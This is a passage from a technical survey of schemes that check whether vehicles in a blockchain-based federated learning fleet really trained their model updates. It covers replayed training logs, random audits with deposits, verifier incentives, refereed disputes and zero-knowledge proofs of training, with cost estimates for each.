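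A round of federated learning may also be too short for watermarks. In the CIFAR experiments, a watermark took about 200 to 600 training steps to become embedded in the weights. An honest vehicle with 1,000 images, training for five epochs in batches of 50, takes only 100 steps per round.

### Moving the log into federated learning

In a fleet, each vehicle would keep a log of its local training for the round. The first checkpoint would be the shared model, and the difference between the last checkpoint and the first would be the vehicle's update. The fleet would need to check that each logged segment begins where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues note that without this check, a prover could log one run and submit the model from another.

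Because each vehicle starts from the shared model, the verifier no longer needs to test whether the initial weights are random. It only has to compare the first checkpoint with the public shared model, which is simpler and more reliable. This also helps it detect a log reused from an earlier round, because that log begins with the wrong model. But the original test made the prover account for all the training from random weights to a working model, whereas a vehicle has to account for only one short stretch. Late in training, when the shared model changes little from round to round, an honest update may not be much larger than the noise in a replay.

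With the 200-megabyte model from the earlier examples and a checkpoint every two steps, an honest vehicle's 100 steps produce 50 checkpoints, or 10 gigabytes per round. Under Jia and colleagues' rule, the verifier needs all of them to find the largest updates, and uploading them at 4 megabits a second would take about five and a half hours. With random selection, the vehicle can publish a fingerprint of the whole log and then send only the checkpoints at either end of each stretch drawn. Five stretches would come to 2 gigabytes and still take more than an hour to upload, compared with about seven minutes for an ordinary update.

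### How much data a replay reveals

Training cannot be replayed without the data, so every replayed step exposes a batch of images to the verifier. Jia and colleagues calculate how many. In each epoch, an image has a chance of $Qk/S$ of being in a replayed step, so the chance that the verifier sees it at least once, and hence the expected share of the dataset revealed, is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^{E}$$

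If the verifier replays one stretch of two steps in each epoch of 20 steps, $Qk/S$ is 0.1. Over the five local epochs of a single round, it can expect to see 41% of the dataset, or about 410 of the vehicle's 1,000 images. If the vehicle trains on the same images for ten rounds and the verifier checks each one, the share rises to 99.5% over the 50 epochs. Even light checks can reveal much of the dataset over a long run. In the 200-epoch experiments, replaying one step out of 390 in each epoch would have revealed 40% of the images.

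Federated learning is meant to keep those images on the vehicle. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme requires sharing the training data, and suggest that the prover and verifier could do the calculation jointly under encryption, which would take more computation. Fang and colleagues recommend committing to the data and sending images over a secure channel only when the verifier asks for them. This keeps the images from the public, but the verifier still sees the ones it requests.

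A similar problem arises in arms-control proposals for AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that partial re-running can verify practically every property of a training run, but only if the developer hands the full record to a data centre that both sides trust. Vehicles with many different owners may not have such a data centre, which is one reason for using a blockchain.

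The checkpoints are also sensitive. Masking updates does little to protect a vehicle's data if the vehicle must show the verifier its intermediate models. With batches of 50, the change between two checkpoints taken two steps apart comes from only 100 images, so it may reveal more about those images than the final update, which comes from all 1,000.

### What a log establishes about the tenth vehicle

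The tenth vehicle's claim of 9,000 images implies 900 training steps. Its 100 real images require only ten, so a log of those steps would be too short. The log also deals with several of the tricks that defeated BlockFL's time check. A vehicle that sits idle or submits random numbers has no real training to replay, so the verifier will probably notice if the tolerance is tight and the draws are random.

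The vehicle can still run all 900 steps by repeating its 100 images, and each replay will then match the log as closely as an honest vehicle's would. In the original scheme, each signature in the log covers a whole batch, so copies of an image in different batches go unnoticed. A separate fingerprint for each image would expose exact copies, but changing a single pixel in a copy changes its fingerprint.

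The replayed images would reveal the vehicle's padding. A verifier that replayed a tenth of each epoch would receive about 3,690 of the 9,000 files, with an average of 37 copies of each picture. Software could quickly find these near-duplicates, although none of the replay schemes includes such a search. The search would need vehicles to disclose their raw images, which is what makes replay unattractive to honest ones, and it would miss pictures that the vehicle had generated by computer or obtained from another car. Detecting those pictures requires evidence about the data themselves, such as the proofs of training data in a later section.

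Jia and colleagues have the prover publish the data signatures with the log, after training. This stops a vehicle from changing its data once it has submitted the log, but the vehicle can still assemble whatever dataset it likes beforehand. For stricter data binding, the fleet would have to make vehicles register their datasets before the task begins.

A vehicle that copies a neighbour's update can't produce the checkpoints and images used to compute it, so it would fail a replay. But two vehicles with the same owner could share one log. Zhang and Yu's TrustFL scheme requires participants to train on different data each round, chosen by a fixed rule. If the rule also depended on the vehicle's identity, a shared log would contain the wrong batches for at least one vehicle.

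For the tenth vehicle, the log mainly means that cheating uses some electricity. In the earlier payment example, a vehicle earned a hundredth of a cent per image, and training on 1,000 images cost 2 cents. At those rates, the tenth vehicle makes a profit of 0.8 cents per round if it is honest. If it claims 9,000 images and runs all 900 steps, it collects 90 cents, spends 18 cents on training, and keeps 72.

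## Random audits that make cheating unprofitable

Replaying part of a training log does not reliably reveal whether the log is false. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, which they call incentive security. Some cheating will go undetected, but a trainer that cheats earns less on average than one that does all the work, which is enough to deter a rational trainer from cheating.

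The scheme is designed for markets in which a client pays strangers to train a model. The client supplies the data, so both the trainer and whoever checks the work have it.

### Assigned seeds and committed stages

A job runs as follows.

1. The client publishes the dataset, the starting model and the training settings.
2. The trainer calculates a seed from the latest block on the blockchain and its own identity. The seed fixes the random choices in training, such as which images go into which batch.
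3. The trainer works through the job in stages of one or more epochs. It saves the weights after each stage and publishes a commitment to them.
4. The verifier then draws some stages at random and announces them.
5. The trainer hands over the weights from before and after each drawn stage. The verifier checks them against the commitments, repeats the stage with the same seed, and compares the results.
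6. If every drawn stage matches, the trainer gets paid. A single mismatch costs it the whole payment and, in a stricter version, a deposit as well.

Nobody can predict the next block, so a trainer cannot prepare a finished model in advance and submit it as new work. A log copied from another trainer also fails, because each trainer's batches depend on their identity.

The seed also leaves only one correct result for each stage, apart from rounding, so the verifier can insist on a nearly exact match. The original proof-of-learning had a wide tolerance, which the false logs that defeated it exploited. To deal with rounding, Zhao and colleagues suggest high-precision arithmetic and a tolerance too small to exploit. They ran their experiments on a single computer, so the results don't show how well this works across different processors.

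*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a study of audits of outsourced fine-tuning, warns that if a verifier starts checking before training ends, the timing of its checks may reveal how it picks its samples.

### What a cheat earns

Suppose a job has 100 stages, and the trainer skips ten of them and makes up the missing weights. The verifier replays 20 stages drawn at random with replacement, so the same stage can come up twice. Each draw has a 90% chance of landing on an honest stage, so the trainer escapes detection with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. Zhao and colleagues draw without replacement, which reduces this to 9.5%.

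Let $R$ be the pay, $c$ the cost of training every stage, $F$ the deposit, $s$ the share of stages skipped and $m$ the number of replays. If faking a stage costs nothing, the trainer's average profit is

$$u(s) = (1-s)^m R - \left(1-(1-s)^m\right)F - (1-s)\,c$$

The first term is the pay, which the trainer receives only if every drawn stage is honest. The second is the expected loss of the deposit, and the third is the cost of the stages the trainer did train. The table uses the pay of 10 cents and the training cost of 2 cents from the earlier inspection example.

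| Stages skipped | Chance of passing 20 replays | Average profit, no deposit | Average profit, 10-cent deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 8.00 cents | 8.00 cents |
| 1 | 82% | 6.20 cents | 4.38 cents |
| 10 | 12% | −0.58 cents | −9.37 cents |
| 50 | about one in a million | −1.00 cents | −11.00 cents |
| 100 | 0% | 0 cents | −10.00 cents |

A trainer that skips ten stages saves 0.2 cents of computing and puts 10 cents of pay at risk.

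In this example, a single replay would be enough to deter cheating. With $m=1$ and no deposit, the trainer's profit simplifies to $(1-s)(R-c)$, which is highest when it skips nothing. But a trainer that skipped ten stages anyway would pass 90% of the time, so a client that needs the whole job done would want more replays.

### How many stages to replay

Two complications raise the number of replays the proof requires. A cheating trainer may disguise a skipped stage, so that a replay exposes it only with probability $d$. Trainers may also race for the same job, in which case skipping stages improves the chance of finishing first. Zhao and colleagues describe the race with a number $\lambda$, which limits how fast a trainer's chance of winning can fall as it does more of the work. Without a race, $\lambda$ is zero.

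They prove that honest training pays best without any deposit if the pay is slightly more than enough to make honest work profitable and

$$m \ge \frac{2}{d}\max\left\{1+\frac{\lambda R}{c},\; \ln\frac{TR}{c}\right\}$$

where $T$ is the number of stages. With a deposit, the pay only has to make honest work profitable, and the condition becomes

$$m > \frac{1}{d}\max\left\{\frac{c}{F},\; \lambda\right\}$$

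Suppose the pay is twice the training cost, there is no race and $d$ is one half. Without a deposit, the formula gives 31 replays for a job of 1,000 stages and 40 for one of 10,000, so each verifier repeats 3.1% of the shorter job and 0.4% of the longer one. With a deposit equal to the pay, two replays are enough for a job of any length.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the share of the work that a verifier repeats for a job of $E$ epochs shrinks in proportion to $\log E/E$ without a deposit and to $1/E$ with one. In the original proof-of-learning, the share stays the same however long the job is.

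They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST for 1,000 stages of one epoch each. Trainers were paid twice the cost of training and put down no deposit, and five verifiers checked each job. When each verifier replayed 50 stages, an honest run took 2,782 seconds to train and 171 seconds to verify, an overhead of 6.1% for each verifier and about 31% for all five. Submitting a ready-made model, another trainer's model or random weights never worked. Skipping part of the job sometimes worked, but once verifiers replayed ten or more stages, a trainer lost money unless it had done at least 90% of the work. When trainers did not race one another, honest training earned the most even with one replay.

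### The verifier's dilemma

These calculations assume that the verifier does its job. But, as in the supervision game, checking wastes money when everyone is honest, so a verifier is tempted to approve every log without looking. This problem is called the verifier's dilemma.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the dilemma has no solution if verifiers report only "pass" or "fail" and checking costs anything, because no set of payments then makes honesty the best choice for both the trainer and the verifiers.

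A bounty for catching cheats does not solve the problem, because it pays nothing when there are no cheats. In the 100-stage example, replaying one stage costs 0.02 cents. If the verifier earns 10 cents more for exposing a cheat than for approving a log, checking loses money when fewer than one trainer in 500 cheats. *It Takes Two* (2024) makes the general point that no fixed reward covers the cost of checking as the share of cheats approaches zero.

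The problem is older than decentralised training. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposed changing the rules of Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts, to let other parties challenge results and earn rewards for finding errors. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) found that small miners are the most tempted to skip checks, and that the temptation grows as invalid transactions become rarer. It suggests that operators might do well to ensure that some transactions are invalid.

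TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computation from a blockchain, deliberately forces a wrong answer about once in every thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to verifiers that report it, according to *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019). Verifiers cannot tell which tasks contain a planted error, so they have a reason to check them all. If checking a task costs 2 cents, the jackpot has to be at least 20 dollars.

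*Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023), a paper on systems that process transactions outside the main blockchain, raises two practical objections to planting errors for verifiers to find. If only certain operators plant errors, verifiers may check only those operators, and someone has to pay for the deposits lost each time a verifier catches a planted error.

### Flags instead of errors

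Planted errors work badly in training because every later stage starts from the resulting wrong weights. Zhao and colleagues instead use flags that do no damage. Each stage has a normal seed and two alternative seeds. The trainer secretly picks a share of the stages (20% in the experiments), trains each with one of its alternative seeds, and commits to the list. These stages are still proper training, just with different batches.

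A verifier that gets a mismatch with the normal seed replays the stage with one of the alternative seeds and reports which flag it found. There is more than one kind of flag because otherwise a verifier could report a flag after any mismatch and skip the second replay. A correctly reported flag earns a bounty, and a wrong report costs twice the bounty. With 20% of stages flagged, the bounty has to be more than 11 times the cost of replaying a stage, or 0.22 cents in the running example. At that bounty, an honest verifier makes about 0.02 cents on average for each stage it checks, while one that always reports "normal" without replaying anything loses about 0.09 cents.

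Flags also let a trainer disguise a skipped stage by listing it as a flag. A verifier that fails to match the normal seed and one alternative will assume that the trainer used the other. There is a 50% chance that this is the flag the cheat listed, which is why $d$ was one half in the calculation above. The trainer that skipped ten stages now passes 20 replays 36% of the time and makes 1.8 cents on average, still much less than the 8 cents for honest work. *SEDULity*, which builds on this design, points out that a trainer can't overuse the trick, because the protocol fixes the share of flags and a log with too many looks suspicious.

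Flags deal with lazy verifiers, but a verifier can also lie on purpose. Zhao and colleagues have five verifiers check the same stages and commit to their answers before revealing them. At least three must agree. To deter cheating as strongly as they would if all were honest, the five have to replay 60% more stages if one of them colludes with the trainer, and four times as many if two do.

### Settling a disagreement between two trainers

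Another way to check rented training is to hire two trainers for the same job and investigate only if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Gensyn in which a referee with little computing power can then identify which trainer is wrong. The result is correct if at least one trainer is honest.

Two trainers that start from the same weights and finish with different ones must have diverged at some step. Each trainer saves, for example, 20 checkpoints and sends the referee their fingerprints. The referee finds the first pair that differ, and the trainers re-run the steps between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until the dispute is down to one step. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the trainers repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat less than 1.1% but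 need much more storage, a few terabytes for a language model with 8 billion weights.

One training step is a fixed sequence of operations, mostly matrix multiplications. The trainers send fingerprints of each operation's inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first operation where the fingerprints differ. If the trainers agree on its inputs but disagree on its output, the referee runs only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

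The method requires honest trainers to get identical results down to the last digit. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every processor add numbers in the same order. It slowed training of a language model with a billion weights by 67% on a large graphics processor and by 374% on a smaller one. DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, took 3.6 to 4.1 times as long to train as it did without RepOps. A 200-megabyte vehicle model would have about 50 million weights at four bytes each, so its slowdown would probably be closer to DistilBERT's.

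Every job therefore needs at least twice the computing, or about 3.3 times with the 67% slowdown. If both trainers cheat in the same way, the referee has no disagreement to settle, and Arun and colleagues note that trainers renting the same data centre might share a fault.

A referee can also compare finished models. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) proves that a verifier with two rival provers, one of them honest, can pick a model nearly as good as the better of two. The provers report the models' answers and the true answers on sample inputs, and the verifier needs to look up only one item on which they disagree. This could greatly reduce the number of labelled images a fleet needs for testing, although the provers must still know the true answers. The method measures only quality, so a copied model could win.

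### Blockchains that vote on the result

Other designs have many trainers repeat the same work and vote on the result. *Proof of Training* (Krzywiecki and Wechta, 2025) describes a blockchain where a client publishes a model and a dataset split into stages. Computers on the network download a stage, do the training for it and publish a vote for the resulting weights. The client decides in advance how many matching votes it requires, and each vote means running the training again.

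A computer could skip the training and copy weights that another has published. To prevent this, each voter has to prove that it knows a value that appears only during training. The software normally averages the model's errors on the images in a batch and discards the separate errors. Voters instead combine the separate errors into a fingerprint, which nobody can work out from the weights alone. Computers that have trained the same stage can check the claim. Voters also need to hold some of the blockchain's currency, which limits voting under many names. Krzywiecki and Wechta have built only a proof of concept, and they acknowledge that the public dataset will put off private companies.

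### Accepting the result by default

In optimistic verification, the client accepts a result unless someone challenges it within a set period. According to *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), one honest challenger is enough, but the period often lasts several days. A fleet that trains a round every few minutes could not wait that long before starting the next.

OVIG, the gradient-comparison system of Su and colleagues, also accepts results by default, but a committee replays a random sample of the job after the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, so the system does not rely on anyone objecting. Su and colleagues estimated the cost of fine-tuning part of a language model for a million steps, with a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and a committee of five.

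| Share of the job replayed | Committee's cost | Deposit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.24 | $2,436 |
| 5% | $6.20 | $493 |
| 10% | $12.40 | $256 |

Fewer replays save a few dollars but require a much larger deposit. Keeping a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts the trainer's storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes.

OVIG tolerates small differences between processors, so it avoids the slowdown of RepOps, and its overhead is far lower than that of running a second trainer. But it needs most of its committee to be honest, whereas Verde needs only one honest trainer. Su and colleagues pay the committee a fee that covers its costs and assume that most members do the replays, so they leave solving the verifier's dilemma to other protocols.

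### When the training data stay in the car

In all of these schemes, the trainer and the checker have the same data, but in federated learning only the vehicle doing the training has them. Verde and the voting blockchains cannot work without sharing data, because a second vehicle would need the same images to repeat the job.

Random audits could work if vehicles revealed the images behind each replayed stage. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of audits for outsourced fine-tuning, lists one scheme, PoL-BFL, that already combines sampled checks with a federated ledger. Even a light audit that replayed one two-step stage per round would show the verifier about 65% of an honest vehicle's 1,000 images over ten rounds. With flags, all five verifiers would see those images.

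Several parts of the design would suit a fleet well. Seeds tied to the round and the vehicle's identity would give good evidence of freshness. A fleet could also use flags to keep its verifiers attentive without harming the shared model.

Differences between vehicles are harder to handle. When Su and colleagues set OVIG's limits on one dataset and applied them to another, the check wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of honest stretches. At that worst-case rate, an honest vehicle would fail at least one of 25 replays about 24% of the time, compared with 1.1% for a single replay. A fleet with varied data and processors therefore has a reason to replay fewer stretches per audit.

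Rented training also removes the incentive for the tenth vehicle's main trick, claiming more data than it has, because the client sets the size of the job. In a fleet, each vehicle declares its own dataset and the fleet pays accordingly. If the tenth vehicle claims 9,000 images and skips most of the 900 steps, an audit will probably catch it. But, as with the original proof-of-learning, it can pass every replay by running all the steps on copies of its 100 images, and still make a profit.

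### Trainers that want to spoil the model

Incentive security assumes that a trainer cares only about its pay and its costs. A saboteur may accept a loss and may need to change only a small part of the run. Su and colleagues tampered with 100 of an image classifier's 10,000 training steps for each of ten chosen images. The classifier then gave the wrong answer they wanted on all ten, while its overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

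Audits are weak against such small changes. Zhao and colleagues show that replaying 50 of 1,000 stages has a 99% chance of catching a trainer only if it cheated on at least 184 stages. A saboteur that tampered with ten stages and listed them as flags would pass about 78% of the time. They suggest that verifiers also check unusually large updates first, but leave the details to future work.

A larger deposit helps only if the fleet knows how much the sabotage is worth to the attacker. Su and colleagues include this value in their deposit formula. With 5% of the job replayed, deterring an attacker that would gain $1,000 from a corrupted model takes a deposit of about $21,000. No deposit deters an attacker that does not care about money.

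A saboteur in a fleet doesn't have to risk its deposit, because it supplies the training data. If it trains correctly on harmful images, every replay will match, and the fleet will pay it for the work.

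## Zero-knowledge proofs that a local update was computed correctly

Replay and random audits both show a verifier some of the vehicle's images. With a zero-knowledge proof, the vehicle instead trains on its images and then produces a short file that lets anyone check, without seeing them, that the training followed the declared procedure. However, producing the file takes far more computing than the training itself.

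### What the proof has to guarantee

Every such proof has a public statement and a private witness. For one vehicle in one round, the statement contains the commitment to its dataset, the number of images, the shared model, the training settings, the update, the vehicle's identity and the round number. The witness contains the images, their labels and every intermediate value of the training run. The vehicle must prove that it knows a witness that fits the statement.

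Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that a proof needs. Applied to a vehicle, they are as follows.

- Completeness means that a vehicle that trained honestly can always produce a proof that an honest verifier accepts.
- Soundness means that a vehicle making a false statement has only a negligible chance of acceptance, whatever it tries with realistic computing power.
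- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that the statement is true.
- Succinctness means that the proof's size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation it covers.

The soundness of a zero-knowledge proof stops even a saboteur from faking the computation, whereas the incentive security of random audits does not. The fleet therefore does not need to know a participant's motives or hold a deposit.

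*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, by Garg, Goel and colleagues, formulated the idea of a zero-knowledge proof of training. Its practical protocol covered logistic regression, a model with a single layer of weights.

### Turning a training step into equations

The vehicle first commits to its data by building a Merkle tree. It computes a fingerprint of each image, then repeatedly combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. This last fingerprint commits the vehicle to the whole dataset. To show that an image belongs to the dataset, the vehicle needs only one neighbouring fingerprint from each level of the tree, which for 1,000 images means ten. It does this inside the proof, so the image stays hidden.

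The training step then becomes a list of equations. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ consists of

$$p = wx, \qquad e = p - y, \qquad g = ex, \qquad w' = w - \eta g$$

where $p$ is the prediction, $e$ the error, $g$ the gradient and $w'$ the new weight. With $w = 0.5$, $x = 2$, $y = 3$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the prediction is 1, the error is −2, the gradient is −4 and the new weight is 0.9. The verifier sees both weights and the learning rate, and the proof shows that the vehicle knows an input and an answer that connect them. An input of 4 with an answer of 3 would give the same new weight, as would an input of 1 with an answer of 4.5, so the verifier cannot tell which pair the vehicle used.

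Without a commitment to its data, a vehicle could choose the new weight first and then work out an input and an answer that produce it. It could also return the shared model unchanged by labelling every input with the model's own prediction, which makes the error zero. The fleet can prevent both tricks by making vehicles commit to their data before they receive the shared model.

Real networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs takes a million multiplications per image. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that many proof systems handle these long sums with the sumcheck protocol. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover answers with a short formula. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A prover with the wrong total almost certainly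 fails one of the checks.

Networks also contain functions that additions and multiplications cannot express exactly, such as exponentials. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Practical Federated Learning on Blockchain*, replace them with Taylor expansions, which are sums of powers, and add terms until the error falls below a threshold. For $e^{0.5}$, which is about 1.649, three terms give 1.625 and four give 1.646. Many newer systems instead use a lookup table of every permitted pair of input and output, and the vehicle proves that each pair in its training run appears in the table.

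Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the vehicle has to scale its fractions up and round them. If it stores 1.25 as 125, multiplying 125 by itself gives 15,625, which has two decimal places too many. The vehicle shows that 15,625 equals 156 times 100 plus a remainder of 25, proves that the remainder lies between 0 and 99, and continues with 156.

After this rounding, the whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every processor, so the verifier does not need the tolerance that a cheat could exploit in proof-of-learning. However, the proof covers only the rounded calculation. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems of this kind do not directly guarantee how close the result is to the exact one. They designed a proof where both sides calculate approximately and the verifier almost always rejects an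 answer too far from the exact one. So far the work is theoretical.

### Linking the steps of a round

A round of 100 training steps needs a proof for each step, plus evidence that the steps belong together. Xing and colleagues calculate that a single proof for 100 iterations of simple gradient descent on 90 samples would need more than 100 gigabytes of memory, so they split the training into identical pieces and prove each one separately. A further short proof shows that the output of each piece is the input of the next, so a vehicle cannot join pieces of unrelated runs.

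The statement also has to fix which images go into each batch. Otherwise a vehicle could register 1,000 images and train on the same 50 at every step.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that links training steps by recursion. At step 500, for example, the prover shows that this step is correct and that a valid proof exists for the first 499. The newest proof therefore covers the whole run, and its size doesn't depend on the number of steps.

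### Early systems for federated learning

*Advancing Blockchain-based Federated Learning through Verifiable Off-chain Computations* (Heiss, Grünewald and colleagues, 2022) describes an early blockchain design that keeps the training off the blockchain and puts only the proof and the update on it. A smart contract checks the proof before adding the update to the average, and accepts at most one update per participant in each round.

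Heiss and colleagues tested the design on a health-monitoring task, with eight simulated households training a model to recognise activities from smartwatch readings. The network had nine inputs and six output classes, giving it 54 weights and six biases. On a 16-core desktop computer, a proof for a batch of ten readings took 40 seconds and 4.4 gigabytes of memory. A batch of 40 took 168 seconds and 17.5 gigabytes. Their programming language made it hard to use exponential functions, so the model could learn only linear relationships, and its accuracy levelled off at 79%.

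Xing and colleagues' system, which later surveys call zkPPFL, also hides the updates with random masks that cancel when the updates are added together. Each participant proves that its masked update is the one covered by its training proofs. The fleet can therefore verify updates that nobody can read, which the test-based schemes could not do. Xing and colleagues report a running time of about a minute or less when the proofs are made in parallel. Their models were small, but according to Rizzini and colleagues, one that classified flowers needed 90,000 proofs to train on 75 samples for 1,200 iterations.

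Both systems use Groth16, a proof method that gives very small proofs but needs a trusted setup. Someone has to generate the keys for making and checking proofs, and anyone who keeps the secret numbers used to generate them can forge proofs. In zkPPFL, the task publisher generates the keys, so in a fleet with many owners, a publisher with cars of its own could forge their proofs.

Neither system ties the training to a dataset that the participant registered beforehand, so a participant could invent data, train on it and still produce a valid proof.

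### Falafel

*Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system that covers the whole path from the dataset to the final model for neural networks that many participants train with a central server. Each participant proves that it carried out its local training steps correctly, the server proves that it updated the shared weights correctly, and a trusted auditor checks whether the input data are authentic. Anyone outside the group can then verify the entire process without seeing the local datasets or the participants' intermediate models.

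The design is modular, with separate proofs for separate parts of the calculation that refer to the same commitments, so developers can replace one part without redesigning the rest. Bontekoe and colleagues do not take the common shortcuts of relying on less well-understood cryptographic assumptions or generating the verifier's random numbers with newer hash functions that make proofs faster.

Falafel took about 150 seconds to prove one training round of LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits that usually has about 60,000 weights. At that speed, proving 100 rounds would take just over four hours. The proof was 70 kilobytes, 10 to 15 times smaller than in earlier work. Proving time was similar to that of earlier systems, so Falafel improves mainly on proof size and security assumptions.

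### How large a model can be

Kaizen can prove the training of much larger networks. Its main test used VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, trained in batches of 16. Each step took 22 minutes to prove, although Liang, Guo and colleagues give a figure of about 15. The proof was 1.36 megabytes, and checking it took 103 milliseconds. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen was 43 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs and used at least 224 times less memory.

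Proving time per weight per training example fell more than 8,000-fold in two years, from about 0.07 seconds in the system by Heiss and colleagues to about 8 microseconds in Kaizen. The machines and networks differ, so the comparison shows only the rough scale of the improvement.

Proofs for models with billions of weights are possible if most of the weights stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a trained model and trains only small matrices added to its layers. Xia and colleagues report that a system called VeriLoRA proved one LoRA training step for language models of 3 to 13 billion weights in 122 to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself took. Another system, Verifiable Fine-Tuning (VFT), took 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four data-centre processors, and its proofs took less than 0.2 seconds to check.

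VFT also comes closest to addressing several of the five questions. According to Rizzini and colleagues, its training proof also ties each step to a committed dataset and to the current round, with almost no extra overhead. In principle, a single proof can therefore establish data binding, correct training and freshness.

Xia and colleagues identify several reasons why proving is still slow. AI processors are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, not just the final weights. One LoRA step for a model with 7 billion weights needed about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fitted on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handled one layer at a time. A step for a 13-billion-weight model needed 45 gigabytes at once, which was too much for a 40-gigabyte processor, but it finished in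 327 seconds on the 80-gigabyte one.

### Why so few systems prove the training

Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems for verifiable federated learning. Ten address whether the server combined the updates correctly, six address whether local training was correct, and only two address data binding. Of the six training systems, only zkPPFL and Federify use zero-knowledge proofs. The other four use attested hardware, which adds less overhead but requires trusting the processor's maker.

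Difficulty and computing time are not the main reasons that few schemes bind their proofs to committed data. Rizzini and colleagues rate data binding four out of five for ease of implementation, and correct training one out of five. In one small test, a participant took 26 milliseconds to prove the link to committed data.

They give several reasons why full proofs of training remain small in scale. A training step runs the network forwards to get an answer and then backwards to work out the corrections, and proving the whole step takes roughly 100 times as much work as proving the answer alone. Functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, do not fit easily into the equations the proofs use. Layers of different shapes need padding, which adds more work. In federated learning, every participant has to do this work on its own hardware.

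Designers therefore use toy models, move most of the computation outside the part they verify, or prove something easier than training. Federify, for example, handles only naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier. *OPFL* (2026) proposes a return to replay and cites the difficulty of scaling these proofs as one reason.

### Proofs of something weaker than training

Several systems use zero-knowledge proofs but do not prove that any training took place. Rizzini and colleagues describe ACORN, which combines masked updates with a proof that each hidden update stays within set limits on its size. This stops a saboteur from overwhelming the average with one enormous update. For the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20, the proof took 76 seconds to generate on a laptop processor and 0.3 seconds to check. Proving time grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so even this limited proof would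 take almost four hours for the 50 million weights of a 200-megabyte vehicle model.

VerifBFL proves that a model reached a certain accuracy. The proof took 82 seconds for a small network on MNIST. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) calls its consensus rule zero-knowledge proof of training, but the rule ranks submitted models by their proven accuracy, so it is a proof of performance.

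Liang, Guo and colleagues also prove a model's test score. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test data, so the trainer cannot adapt the model to that data. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The time does not depend on how long the training lasted. In a fleet, this approach would let testers score a model without reading its weights and would stop vehicles from training on the test images. It would not stop a vehicle from returning the shared model unchanged.

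Taherpour and Wang's extended scheme is meant to catch vehicles that take a single training step and scale the result down to a tiny change. Vehicles must prove that their update is large enough and that it alters the model's internal representations. A cheating vehicle could respond by scaling the single step up instead.

*FedPoP* (2025) gives each active participant a proof of participation, which it can later use to show anonymously that it helped to train a model. The proof does not show how the participant computed its update. *Nautilus* (2026), a framework for vehicles, edge servers and the cloud, uses zero-knowledge proofs to check that vehicles followed their assigned settings, such as how much of each update to send.

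| System | What the proof shows | How a free-rider could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| ACORN | The update stays within size limits | Send zeros or a little random noise |
| VerifBFL | The model reaches a certain accuracy | Return the shared model |
| zkLLMPoT | The committed model reaches a score on test data chosen later | Return the shared model |
| Taherpour and Wang's scheme | The update is large enough and changes the model's internal representations | Take one training step and scale it up |
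| FedPoP | The participant took part in the training | Take part with any update that the server accepts |

### What one round would cost a vehicle

The honest vehicle in the earlier examples takes 100 training steps per round, each on 50 images, so the table shows the published times per step multiplied by 100.

| Based on | What it trained | Proving time for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | All 10 million weights of an image network | 37 hours |
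| VeriLoRA | Small additions to a language model | 3.4 to 6.9 hours |
| VFT | Small additions to a language model | 28 to 52 minutes |

The Kaizen estimate is probably too low for a vehicle, because it assumes that a batch of 50 takes no longer to prove than a batch of 16. If the proving time grew in proportion to the number of images, the proof would take almost five days. The running example's model also has five times as many weights. The other two estimates come from data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory, which a car is unlikely to have. The vehicle could rent such processors, but it would have to send them its images.

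The burden on everyone else is much lower. A 1.36-megabyte proof adds less than 1% to a 200-megabyte update, and checking ten of them at Kaizen's speed takes about a second, so a verifier has almost no reason to skip the check. By comparison, a replay of five stretches required each vehicle to upload 2 gigabytes.

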